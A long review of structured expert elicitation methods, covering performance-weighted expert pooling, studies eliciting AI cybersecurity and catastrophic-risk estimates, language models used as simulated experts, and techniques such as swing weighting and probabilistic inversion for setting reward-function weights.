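| Expert | Counts in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.0002 | 0 |
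| Bruno | 3, 7, 8, 2 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Carla | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Ada gives the narrowest ranges but gets no weight. Even without the cutoff, her weight would be negligible, because calibration scores differ by factors of thousands and information scores usually differ by much less. Analysts often try each expert's calibration score as the cutoff and keep the one that gives the combined answer the best score. If that cutoff is the highest calibration score on the panel, the best-calibrated expert gets all the weight.

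To combine the answers, the analysts turn each expert's percentiles into a full probability distribution and take the weighted average of the distributions. They don't average the percentiles themselves, because that can produce a range that every expert considers very unlikely. For example, if one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging their percentiles gives a 90% range from 5 to 6. Averaging their distributions gives a wide range that covers both opinions.

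### Weighted experts against equal ones

Most experts fail the calibration test. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in the 33 studies that used the Classical Model between 2006 and March 2015. Hanea and Nane found a similar pattern in older studies, where 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05 on calibration. These experts were chosen for their knowledge of the subject, so people can evidently know a field well and still misjudge how much they don't know about it.

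Combining the experts' answers corrects for most of their individual overconfidence, because pooling widens the ranges wherever the experts disagree. Hanea and Nane examined 222 combined answers from 74 studies, a third of them weighting the experts equally, and only 6.7% of the combined answers scored below 0.05.

It is harder to establish whether performance weights beat equal ones. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that they did on the seed questions in all but one of the 33 studies. But those questions also set the weights, so the comparison favors performance weighting.

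A fairer test is cross-validation, in which analysts set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the result on the rest. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, did this for 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, using 80% of the questions in each study to set the weights. Ten seed questions can be split into eight for the weights and two for the test in 45 ways, and they averaged the results over all 45.

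Performance weighting had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about twice in ten million tries. Performance weighting scored higher on information but slightly lower on calibration. Its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. In the 33 studies of the 2017 paper, its ranges were about twice as informative as those from equal weighting.

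Whether this is an improvement depends on what the numbers are for. A safety engineer who mainly fears being surprised may prefer the wide ranges that equal weights produce. Someone choosing between two options may find those ranges too wide to be useful, and would accept a slightly higher risk of error to get narrower ones. Multiplying the two scores, as the method's inventor proposed, is one way to make that trade-off.

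The gain also depends on the panel. Performance weights typically made the combined score 1.6 times as high. The factor was 2 where the method gave all the weight to the best expert, and only 1.2 where even the best expert had a calibration score below 0.5. Performance weighting therefore works mostly by finding one or two people who estimate well, and it can't help much if the panel has none.

### Best guesses

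Reward functions and rubrics use single numbers, not ranges. Hanea and Nane accept that, for single-number estimates, weighting experts equally often works about as well as weighting them by performance. They recommend performance weights mainly for describing uncertainty.

Cooke and colleagues compared the errors of best guesses on 570 of their seed questions. The ordinary method, averaging the experts' medians, gave errors 1.65 times as large as those from the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as those from the median of the equally weighted one. Both figures are geometric means of the error ratios on each question.

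The paper calls the first figure a 65% improvement, but a ratio of 1.65 means the errors fell to 1/1.65 of their former size, a reduction of about 39%. Equal weights reduced them by 32%. The two ratios differ by a factor of 1.13, so performance-based weights made errors only about 12% smaller than equal weights did, when tested on the same questions used to set them. Most of the benefit came from asking for ranges and pooling the full distributions, neither of which requires seed questions.

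Averaging experts' medians can give a much worse estimate than pooling their distributions. In a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, presumably because a few very high guesses pulled the average up, while the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. A developer who needs a panel's estimate of how often some advice would injure people could pool the panel's distributions in the same way with little extra work.

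### The dispute over cross-validation

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen criticized the evidence for performance weighting because its supporters had tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. When he left out one seed question at a time, set the weights with the others and tested them on the one left out, the advantage over equal weights was no longer clear.

Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weighting. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, with counts of 2, 4, 3 and 1, and so has a calibration score of 0.31. If the analysts remove one of the two questions on which the truth fell below the expert's range, the counts become 1, 4, 3 and 1, and the score rises to 0.73. The test is then run on the removed question, so each expert gets too much weight on the questions that expert got wrong.

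Holding out more questions reduces this bias but leaves fewer for setting the weights, and weights based on three or four questions are mostly noise. An earlier index averaged over every possible split, including those with very small training sets. Colson and Cooke thought these small sets were of dubious value, so they trained on 80% of the questions, which is enough to tell experts apart. With that split, performance weighting did better in 26 of their 33 studies. The choice is reasonable, but a skeptic may object that supporters of the method made it in the same paper that shows how the results change with the size of the training set.

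An 80% split leaves very few questions for the test. On two questions, even a badly overconfident panel often appears well calibrated, so the average calibration scores of 0.43 and 0.54 are weak evidence of how well calibrated either method is. The weights are also unstable. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, and Cooke and colleagues could choose 13 of the 16 in 560 ways. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these versions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from none of the total to all of it. Cooke and colleagues concede that cross-validation therefore supports the method in general but not the weights used in any one study.

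They also tried to show directly that experts differ in skill. For each study, they created 1,000 scrambled panels by shuffling the answers to each seed question among the experts. If good scores were due to luck, the real panels would score about the same as the scrambled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than those of 95% of its scrambled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. They estimated that roughly a fifth of the panels had no differences in skill.

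The test shows that some people are consistently better across the questions of a single session, but not that they would be better again a year later, since nobody repeated the seed questions. It also doesn't refute the belief that equal weights are at least as good as performance-based weights, although Cooke and colleagues conclude that it does. Experts can differ in skill even when ten or fifteen questions are too few to measure the differences well, and equal weights may then do better than badly measured ones.

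Hanea and Nane report that some specialists in expert judgment still reject the Classical Model. Cooke and colleagues see the main obstacles as practical. Finding good seed questions takes deep knowledge of the field, and analysts have to understand the statistics well enough to explain them to the people who commissioned the study.

### Experts on AI risk

Researchers who study the risks of AI have begun to use these procedures. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study that asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of a language model. The researchers told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without help. They then showed them five hacking puzzles and asked them to assume, for each one, that it was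 the hardest the model could solve. The easiest had taken the fastest human team 7 minutes and the hardest five and a half hours.

The study followed a quick version of the IDEA protocol. The experts had seven and a half minutes for a first estimate of each puzzle, five for discussion and two and a half to revise. Seven people answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two participants who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining experts put the probability at 30 to 35% with the models of the time and at 40 to 65% with one that could solve the hardest puzzles. Discussion is supposed to correct such misunderstandings but didn't correct these two, perhaps because five minutes was not enough.

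A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), followed in December 2025. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated how AI would change a type of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. The researchers broke the risk into ten factors, including the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Each expert estimated every factor at five levels of AI ability, making about 50 estimates per round, all in the four-part format. The experts worked alone, met online to discuss their reasons with professional forecasters, and then estimated again.

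The researchers in this study gave every expert equal weight and didn't score them on seed questions, so they had to look for signs of trouble in the answers themselves. One expert's estimate of the risk with AI was only a third of the figure the researchers had supplied for the risk without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as people should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. As the researchers point out, the whole group could be wrong, and none of these checks would reveal it.

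The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Similarly, the mock jurors agreed far more when they rated punishment on a bounded scale than when they set it in dollars.

The main drawback is the time it takes. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report that each expert may need up to a month of part-time work for a single type of attack. They also describe a small test of expert review, a less time-consuming alternative. They secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. With one reviewer, this is only an encouraging anecdote, but experts may generally find it easier to spot a bad number than to produce a good one.

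The largest recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each of 24 risks in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming that companies and governments take sensible precautions. They also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for addressing it. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them.

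On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if current practices continue. Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarize beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. The experts specialize in AI risk, not in forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The structure of a Delphi study doesn't correct for that, because three rounds of feedback can remove misunderstandings but can't reveal whether the whole panel is too pessimistic.

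The scale itself contains a value judgment. "Catastrophic" meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At the US Department of Transportation's 2020 figure of $11.6 million per statistical life, a million deaths would equal a loss of $11.6 trillion, 116 times the financial threshold. During testing, the researchers had raised that threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. Two experts who agree about everything that will happen could therefore give very different probabilities if one thinks mainly of money and the other mainly of deaths.

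### Language models as panelists

Language models could make elicitation much cheaper. For the ransomware study, Murray and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, its estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the estimates of total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

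In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested language models on questions with known answers, because a model's estimates can agree with people's and still be wrong. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks and hid the success rate of one AI system at a time. Five simulated experts then estimated the hidden rate from a description of that system and the results of the others. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true values. The average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems.

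The models may have memorized some of the answers, but two of the three benchmarks appeared after their training data ended, and the results on those were nearly as good. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks, the correlation disappeared or turned negative on two of the three benchmarks, so the estimates depended on knowledge about the systems.

The simulated experts were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The ranges had no stated confidence level, so we can't say exactly how overconfident the simulated experts were. A human expert giving 90% ranges on 20 seed questions would badly fail the calibration test with a hit rate of 39%, but could pass with 80%.

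Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. In the malware pilot, two separate groups of experts had given estimates that differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by only 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. In the ice-sheet study, both models were close to the experts on near-term forecasts under mild warming. Under strong warming, however, their median estimate of sea-level rise by 2050 was about 65 millimeters, roughly half the experts' 120.

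For one question in the ransomware study, the models' estimates of the ransom were far too low. The question listed both the share of victims who pay and the amount they pay, but asked only for the amount. The written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. With human experts, finding and fixing such a mistake would have meant reconvening the panel.

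Discussion, in the form of summaries circulated between rounds, brought simulated experts running on the same model into closer agreement but did little to reduce the differences between models. Experts on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before discussion and 0.5 afterwards, while the same character played by different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 afterwards. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that disagreement in the first round, and between models, is a better guide to uncertainty than the spread of the final answers. The same caution about final answers probably applies to human panels that aim for consensus.

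### Why the scores need a true answer

All this evidence concerns quantities that have a true value, even if nobody knows it yet. Parts of the Delphi study fall outside that category. Saeri and colleagues note that better evidence could settle the experts' disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk, because it is largely about facts, but not their disagreement about who is responsible, which is largely about norms.

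The steps of IDEA don't require a true answer. People can privately estimate how much worse a hospital stay is than a misspelled word, discuss their reasons and estimate again. But the evidence that these steps help comes from measuring how close answers came to the truth, which can't be done for this comparison. The calibration score has the same problem, because without a substitute for seed questions, there are no true answers to sort into the four intervals. The information score could still be calculated from the experts' ranges. Used alone, it would give the most weight to Ada, whose ranges were the narrowest but missed the truth half the time.

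## Applying elicitation protocols to values, where no correct answer is known

The people who developed structured expert elicitation generally don't use it for values. *Introduction and Overview of Structured Expert Judgement* (French, Hanea and colleagues, 2021), the opening chapter of a standard collection, limits experts to estimating how likely an event is or how large a quantity is, and excludes "value or preference judgements". French and colleagues give three reasons: science advisers customarily leave values to decision-makers, scientists want to follow the evidence, and the theory of rational choice treats probabilities and values as separate inputs.

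These are good reasons not to let volcanologists decide how many needless evacuations are worth one life. A government can make that judgment after reading their report, but a reward function must already contain a number for it. Since somebody has to supply that number, the only choice is how carefully to ask for it.

A harder objection is that nobody can check the answers. Roger Cooke lists empirical quality control among the principles any such method should follow. In *Building on Foundations*, an interview with Nane and Hanea (2021), he called validating utilities "not hopeless but much less active" than validating probabilities. He also pointed out that the usual axioms of rational choice permit any utilities, so logic alone can't show that someone's values are wrong.

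### Which steps still work

An organizer can also elicit values using the IDEA protocol's format of private estimates before and after a discussion. A clear definition matters at least as much for values as for facts, since one person rating "harm" may be thinking of deaths and another of complaints.

The result of a discussion is harder to interpret, though, because panel members who converge on how bad a hospital stay is may have learned something or may have given in to the most persuasive speaker. The mock juries that deliberated about punitive damages reached more extreme awards, so there is no reason to assume that discussion improves value magnitudes.

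No true number exists for how many unnecessary hospital visits are as bad as one missed emergency, so a range can't be defined by its chance of containing the true number. Organizers could instead ask for a range that has a 90% chance of containing the person's own answer a month from now. They could check these ranges with a retest and, with enough questions, calculate a calibration score. The score would measure how well people predict their own later answers, not whether their values are sound.

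Seed questions can't be used to weight people's judgments about values. An organizer can ask physicians what fraction of untreated heart attacks are fatal and give more influence to those who know, but only on other questions of fact. Knowing the death rate gives a cardiologist no special authority on how much waiting time a life is worth.

### Swing weighting

Decision analysts have asked people about their values for decades, mainly by eliciting weights for different criteria. The handbook *Elicitation* (Dias, Morton and Quigley, 2018) warns against the obvious method of asking how important one criterion is compared with another. People readily answer such questions, but their answers have no definite meaning, because whether money matters more than lives depends on how much money and how many lives.

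In swing weighting, people compare stated amounts of change. In the handbook's example, a buyer imagines a house that has the worst level of every attribute found among the houses on the list. The buyer chooses which attribute to improve first from its worst level to its best. That improvement, or "swing", gets 100 points, and the buyer scores every other swing in proportion to it. Dividing each swing's points by the total gives its weight.

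| Criterion | Worst level | Best level | Swing | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | £220,000 | £120,000 | 100 | 0.38 |
| Location | Outer zone | Central zone | 85 | 0.32 |
| Size | 500 square feet | 700 square feet | 50 | 0.19 |
| Character | No | Yes | 30 | 0.11 |

A different question can check these numbers. Suppose the buyer would be equally happy with a 500-square-foot house at £180,000 and a 700-square-foot house at £220,000. The extra space is then worth as much to the buyer as a price cut from £220,000 to £180,000. If the buyer has separately judged that cut to be worth half as much as the full cut to £120,000, the swing for size should be 50, as in the table.

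A criterion's weight depends on its range. If every house on the list cost between £150,000 and £151,000, the swing for cost would be tiny, however much the buyer cared about money. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjusted their weights too little when the range of a criterion changed, and Gregory Fischer found in 1995 that swing questions reduced this error compared with plain ratings of importance. People can easily make the same mistake with some rubric criteria. A physician who assigns three points to "uses plain language" doesn't know how obscure the alternative would be.

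People also give a criterion more total weight when it is split into parts, as Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt showed in 1988. A developer who splits "accuracy" into doses, timing and side effects, but leaves "tone" whole, will probably raise the total weight of accuracy even though nobody has changed their mind about its importance. One remedy is to ask people to weight accuracy as a whole first, then divide that weight among its parts.

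Adding up weighted scores also assumes that the value of one improvement doesn't depend on the others. Dias and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants somewhere to exercise and cares much less about a swimming pool if there is a park nearby. In this case, an analyst can merge the two criteria into one. Sometimes addition is the wrong operation. Health economists multiply years of life by quality of life, because perfect health for zero years is worth nothing. For the chest-pain chatbot, an explanation of the possible causes may be worth little if the response never mentions an ambulance, and giving the explanation a fixed number of points can't express that dependence.

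### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, from the 1970s, replaces the swings with comparisons of two criteria at a time. People rate how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme difference). The weights are the principal eigenvector of the table of ratings, as in the rubric experiment with GPT-4.1.

The comparisons overlap, so they can contradict each other, and Saaty proposed a measure of how badly they do:

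consistency ratio = ((λ − n) / (n − 1)) / RI.

Here n is the number of criteria and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table, which equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent. RI is the average value of the part in the outer brackets when answers are random, about 0.58 for three criteria. Saaty's rule of thumb is to ask again if the ratio exceeds 0.1.

With three criteria, one can calculate λ by hand. Let t be the first criterion's importance relative to the third as implied by the two steps through the second criterion, divided by the figure the person gives directly. Then

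λ = 1 + t^(1/3) + t^(−1/3).

If a person says that the first criterion is three times as important as the second, and the second three times as important as the third, then the first should be nine times as important as the third. If the person instead says it is five times as important, t is 1.8 and the consistency ratio is 0.03, which passes, while an answer of three gives a t of 3 and a ratio of 0.12, which fails.

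The scale itself can cause a failed consistency check. Someone who rates a fatal error as nine times as important as a confusing answer, and a confusing answer as nine times as important as a typo, should rate the fatal error as 81 times as important as the typo, but the scale stops at 9. If they answer 9, the consistency ratio is 0.48, even though their values are coherent. Saaty's remedy is to compare only criteria of similar importance and link the groups afterwards. Conversely, a person who answers 2, 2 and 4 without thinking passes with a ratio of zero.

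Dias and colleagues mention another criticism, that adding or removing a third option can reverse the order of the other two. The process's usual questions ask about importance without stating ranges, so a good consistency ratio may only mean that the person answered an undefined question consistently.

### Whether people repeat their weights

The most direct evidence on swing weights comes from Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*. They analyzed the answers of 220 Germans who weighted nine aspects of health and wellbeing, such as pain and loneliness, twice within about two weeks. 42% put the same aspect first both times, compared with 11% expected by chance. The intraclass correlation was below 0.40 for five of the nine weights, which the researchers class as poor, and moderate for the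 other four. When they used each person's answers to rank all possible states of health, the rankings from the two sessions correlated at 0.26.

In another part of the survey, most people were consistent about which of two outcomes was worse, but they were barely consistent about how much worse it was. They chose between being dead and being in the worst state of health the questionnaire can describe, and 83% gave the same answer when asked again. After choosing, people placed the option they preferred on a scale from the other option to full health. The intraclass correlation of the resulting values was 0.12.

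Inattention explains some of this. Of the 220 participants, 24 reported a different level of education the second time, and few of them can have graduated in between. Nobody supervised the survey, and half of the participants finished it within about 14 minutes. But the researchers had already excluded the people who gave the most illogical answers, so the unfiltered results would probably look worse.

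As in the repeated oil-spill survey, the group's averages barely changed, even though the 220 people were individually unreliable. The average loss of value per problem was 0.08 on both occasions, and the individual averages differed by 0.004.

Unstable weights may also do little harm to the final decision. In *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods to support wastewater infrastructure*, Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016) repeatedly asked Swiss stakeholders for their weights. The weights changed over time and differed between two versions of swing weighting, yet the same decentralized system came first or second among six options in 92% of the elicitations. In *Preference change in stakeholder group-decision processes in the public sector*, Kuller, Beutler and Lienert (2023) followed 100 stakeholders through workshops held months apart. They often changed their ranking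 of the objectives, but the best and worst options stayed the same.

An option that does well on most criteria will win under many different weights, so this is unsurprising when there are six options. It is only weak evidence that small errors in a reward function are harmless, because training searches over far more behaviors and can find ones that exploit such errors.

### Fitting weights to rankings

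Another approach never asks for a weight. Neslo and Cooke (2011), in *Modeling and Validating Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion*, had 19 people rank states of health and then calculated which weights would produce those rankings. It works like this:

1. The researchers describe each scenario by its scores on the criteria. They used 17 states of health with six criteria, including pain, mobility and the ability to wash and dress.
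2. People rank the scenarios in small groups, in this case five groups of five. Neighboring groups share two scenarios, which shows whether people reverse themselves.
3. A computer creates thousands of imaginary people with random weights and works out how each of them would rank the same scenarios.
4. The program gives some imaginary people more influence and others less, until the population as a whole gives the same rankings as the real people.
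5. The researchers keep some of the real rankings out of the fit and check whether the fitted population predicts them.

The fourth step adjusts how much each imaginary person counts, to fit the real people's rankings. Suppose there are only two criteria, safety and convenience, and the imaginary people's weights for safety are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those with a weight above 0.5 rank scenario A over scenario B, so half of the imaginary people prefer A, compared with 80% of the real people. The program multiplies the influence of the imaginary people who prefer A by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and that of the others by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, which raises the average weight for safety from 0.5 to 0.65. With many rankings, the program adjusts for each in turn and repeats the cycle until the fit stops improving.

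The 0.65 comes only partly from the real people. Their choice of A shows that their weights exceed 0.5, but weights of 0.51 and 0.99 would both lead to that choice, so the program keeps its starting assumption that the weights are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Further rankings narrow that range, but with only a few, the magnitudes depend heavily on the starting assumption.

Thirteen of the 19 people ranked all the repeated pairs consistently, and weights fitted to those thirteen reproduced their rankings closely. The held-out test was less successful. Neslo and Cooke fitted the weights using only the rankings that more than 30% of people had given, then predicted the less popular ones. The individual predictions were poor, and only their average was about right. Even that average is partly guaranteed, because the shares of people who put a given state first, second and so on must add up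 to 100%. Neslo and Cooke call the result "not overwhelming", though hardly anyone tests methods for eliciting values this way.

Neslo, Micheli and colleagues ran a cleaner test in an earlier application, *Modeling Stakeholder Preferences with Probabilistic Inversion* (2008). They asked 64 experts to name and rank the five worst of 30 threats to coastal ecosystems. They then fitted weights for five criteria to the first four places and used them to predict the fifth. Many predictions were close, but the model predicted that 23% of experts would put shipwrecks fifth, and only 3% did. Also, 22% of the first-place choices were threats that another threat equaled or exceeded on every criterion. No set of positive weights can explain those choices. Either the experts misjudged the scenarios or they cared about something the criteria left out. Swing weighting would have missed this, because it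 produces weights for whatever criteria the analyst lists.

In *Probabilistic Inversion in Priority Setting of Emerging Zoonoses* (Kurowicka, Bucura and colleagues, 2010), 11 experts ranked 30 invented animal diseases that can infect people. Only one expert ordered every repeated pair the same way. For the group with the mildest diseases, the researchers couldn't rule out that the experts had ranked at random. The fitted weights also differed between groups of diseases, and the researchers suggest that severe and mild diseases may need separate models. A developer who fits weights to catastrophes should likewise check that they hold for minor annoyances before using them there.

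Neslo and Cooke aim for a distribution that shows how values differ from person to person. They call the search for the values of the group as a whole "a fool's errand". In *Expert Elicitation of Adversary Preferences Using Ordinal Judgments* (2013), experts rank targets by how attractive they would be to an attacker, and their disagreement also remains in the result as uncertainty. A reward function needs single numbers, so a developer who gets a distribution still has to decide whose values to use or how to combine them, but that decision is at least visible.

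### Substitutes for seed questions

Without true answers, researchers have looked for other signs that a person's judgments are good. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed one in 2003. A good judge, they argued, gives different answers to different cases and the same answer to the same case. If a person judges n items r times each,

score = discrimination / inconsistency,

discrimination = r · Σ(Mᵢ − M)² / (n − 1),

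inconsistency = Σ(xᵢⱼ − Mᵢ)² / (n · (r − 1)),

where xᵢⱼ is the person's j-th judgment of item i, Mᵢ is the average for that item and M is the average of everything. A labeler who rates three responses at 20, 40 and 60, and later at 30, 40 and 50, has a discrimination of 450 and an inconsistency of 33.3, so the score is 13.5. Multiplying all the ratings by ten leaves the score unchanged. A labeler who simply counts words would get an enormous score, and Weiss and Shanteau accept that a high score is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it.

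The other candidates are coherence across formats (whether a person's swing weights fit their answers about gambles), success in predicting the person's later choices, and similarity to other judges. The table applies each to two people a developer should worry about.

| Test | Consistent person who misreads the question | Careful person with unusual values |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination over inconsistency | High score | High, unless the unusual view is that the items are equal |
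| Coherence across formats | High if the misreading affects every format | High |
| Prediction of own later choices | High if the misreading lasts | High, unless the model omits what the person cares about |
| Similarity to other judges | Low if the misreading is rare, high if it is common | Low |

Someone who is consistently mistaken can therefore pass all four tests. It is harder to say whether a developer may use the tests as the Classical Model uses calibration, to give some people's values more influence than others'.

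The case for applying these protocols to values is weakest for similarity weighting, which gives more weight to people whose answers resemble other people's. The method works for facts. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues reported in 2019 that doctors whose diagnoses resembled other doctors' tended to be more accurate, presumably because good doctors converge on the correct diagnosis. With values there may be no correct answer to converge on, in which case similarity weighting just gives the majority extra weight. Filters that use agreement to detect careless labelers already remove honest people with minority views.

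The ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is unfair in a less obvious way. Someone who believes that every patient has an equal claim to a kidney will rate all patients the same, every time. Their discrimination is then zero, so their view gets no weight, even though many thoughtful people hold it. Coherence across formats favors people who are comfortable with probabilities. Predicting later choices seems fairest, since it compares people only with themselves, and it can work moderately well. Moolla and colleagues cite a British study of the same type of survey, in which people's weights predicted 78% of the choices that the researchers had left out when calculating those weights. But this measure favors people who follow a simple rule, because subtle judgments are harder to predict, and it would reduce the influence of anyone who changes their mind after thinking harder.

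French and colleagues distinguish an outside decision-maker who consults experts from a group that decides for itself. The decision-maker may reasonably trust some experts more than others, but within a group it seems fair to count members equally, even if some of them think others judge badly. Labelers can be in either position. If a developer surveys the public on how a chatbot should treat political questions, the labelers resemble voters, and none of the four tests justifies giving one person's values more weight. If the developer hires labelers to predict what it would itself prefer, they are experts on a matter of fact. The developer can then answer some comparisons in advance and use them as real seed questions, which makes performance weighting as fair as it is for volcanologists.

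Where labelers resemble voters, the tests can still help identify whom to ask again. Someone whose swing weights contradict their answers about gambles may have misunderstood one of the questions, and talking with them can correct that without reducing anyone's influence.

### What supervision did for health interviews

The EuroQol Group, a research network, runs the largest program that applies a fixed protocol to values. Its questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, describes a person's health state by five aspects with five levels each. Many countries use values for these states when they decide which treatments to pay for. Under the group's protocol, EQ-VT, an interviewer explains the task using an imaginary life in a wheelchair, goes through three practice questions, and then asks ten time trade-off questions and seven questions in which the person chooses between health states.

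Even with a script, answers in the first studies depended partly on who conducted the interview, and some of the data made little sense. *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states* (Yang, van Busschbach and colleagues, 2017) describes one such problem, in which people give a higher value to a health state that is plainly worse. This is a rare case where an answer to a value question can be wrong, so checking for it can catch confusion. The check can't show whether someone who orders the states correctly has put the right distances between them.

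Stolk, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues describe how the EuroQol Group then strengthened the protocol between versions 1.0 and 2.1. The main addition was quality control while a study is running. Software shows whether interviewers are following the protocol, whether their results differ from their colleagues', and whether values fall as the states get worse. Supervisors use these checks to retrain interviewers before they continue. In Indonesia, all seven quality indicators had improved after the second round of feedback.

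That is encouraging, but interviewers also get better with practice, and a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from practice. Supervisors also told the interviewers to improve these same indicators. An interviewer who knows that severe states should get low values might nudge people towards low values, which would make the data look better without reflecting people's values more accurately.

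Analysts can partly correct for these problems after the interviews. Spain's valuation study, the first to use EQ-VT, suffered from them. In *Handling Data Quality Issues to Estimate the Spanish EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, Ramos-Goñi, Craig and Oppe adjusted for them in the statistical model, and agreement with a follow-up study rose from 0.948 to 0.989, where 1 is perfect. The uncorrected figure was already high, so the bad interviews must have had fairly little effect on the national averages.

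Preference data for AI usually comes from people who work online without an interviewer. When researchers ran time trade-offs both online and in person, 41% of online participants failed to give the worst possible state the lowest value, compared with 12% of those interviewed in person. A developer can't interview thousands of labelers, but could check for misunderstandings early, as EuroQol does, perhaps after the first fifty answers instead of after all of them.

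### Six researchers and fifteen works

Nuño Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, tried to elicit magnitudes on a question much closer to the judgments AI developers need. Six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, each spent one to two hours comparing 15 pieces of research. These ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed two works at a time and asked them how many times as valuable one was as the other.

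The six researchers ranked the works in broadly similar orders but disagreed widely about how much more valuable some were than others. One judged the most valuable work to be worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable, while another put the ratio at about four trillion.

They also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin compared four works, from best to worst, and valued the first at twice the second, the second at 100 times the third, and the third at twice the fourth. Those answers imply that the first is worth 400 times the fourth, but Yagudin said 33 when comparing the two directly. Gavin Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but still valued one work at 10 times another in a direct comparison and at 50,000 times through intermediate comparisons.

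Sempere's method takes the geometric mean of the estimates from such routes. For Yagudin's two figures, that would be √(400 · 33), or about 115. Yagudin never gave that number and might not accept it. Averaging makes sense if both figures are noisy estimates of the same underlying value, but if Yagudin had no such value in mind, 115 doesn't estimate anything Yagudin believed.

Part of the trouble was that some participants weren't sure what "value" meant, for instance whether to subtract what would have happened without the work. Linch Zhang, another participant, commented that the impact of research depends on very specific events, such as whether a report changed one funder's decision. Two people with identical values who disagree about such a fact could easily give estimates that differ by a factor of a thousand. Sempere suggests a procedure like the Delphi method for next time, in which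 people estimate alone, remove their own contradictions, and then compare estimates. The experiment doesn't test whether this would help.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a developer needs a reward function for a medical chatbot with three terms: emergencies it misses, unnecessary hospital visits it causes, and time users spend reading. One physician will supply the values. A separate panel first estimates the facts, such as how many missed emergencies end in death, using seed questions and performance weights if the developer has the resources. The physician reads the panel's estimates so that the values don't depend on the physician's own guess about death rates.

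The developer then states a range for each term, per 1,000 conversations, and asks for the swings.

| Term | Worst | Best | Swing | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0.67 | −10 each |
| Unnecessary visits | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0.27 | −1 each |
| Minutes of reading | 3,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.07 | −0.005 each |

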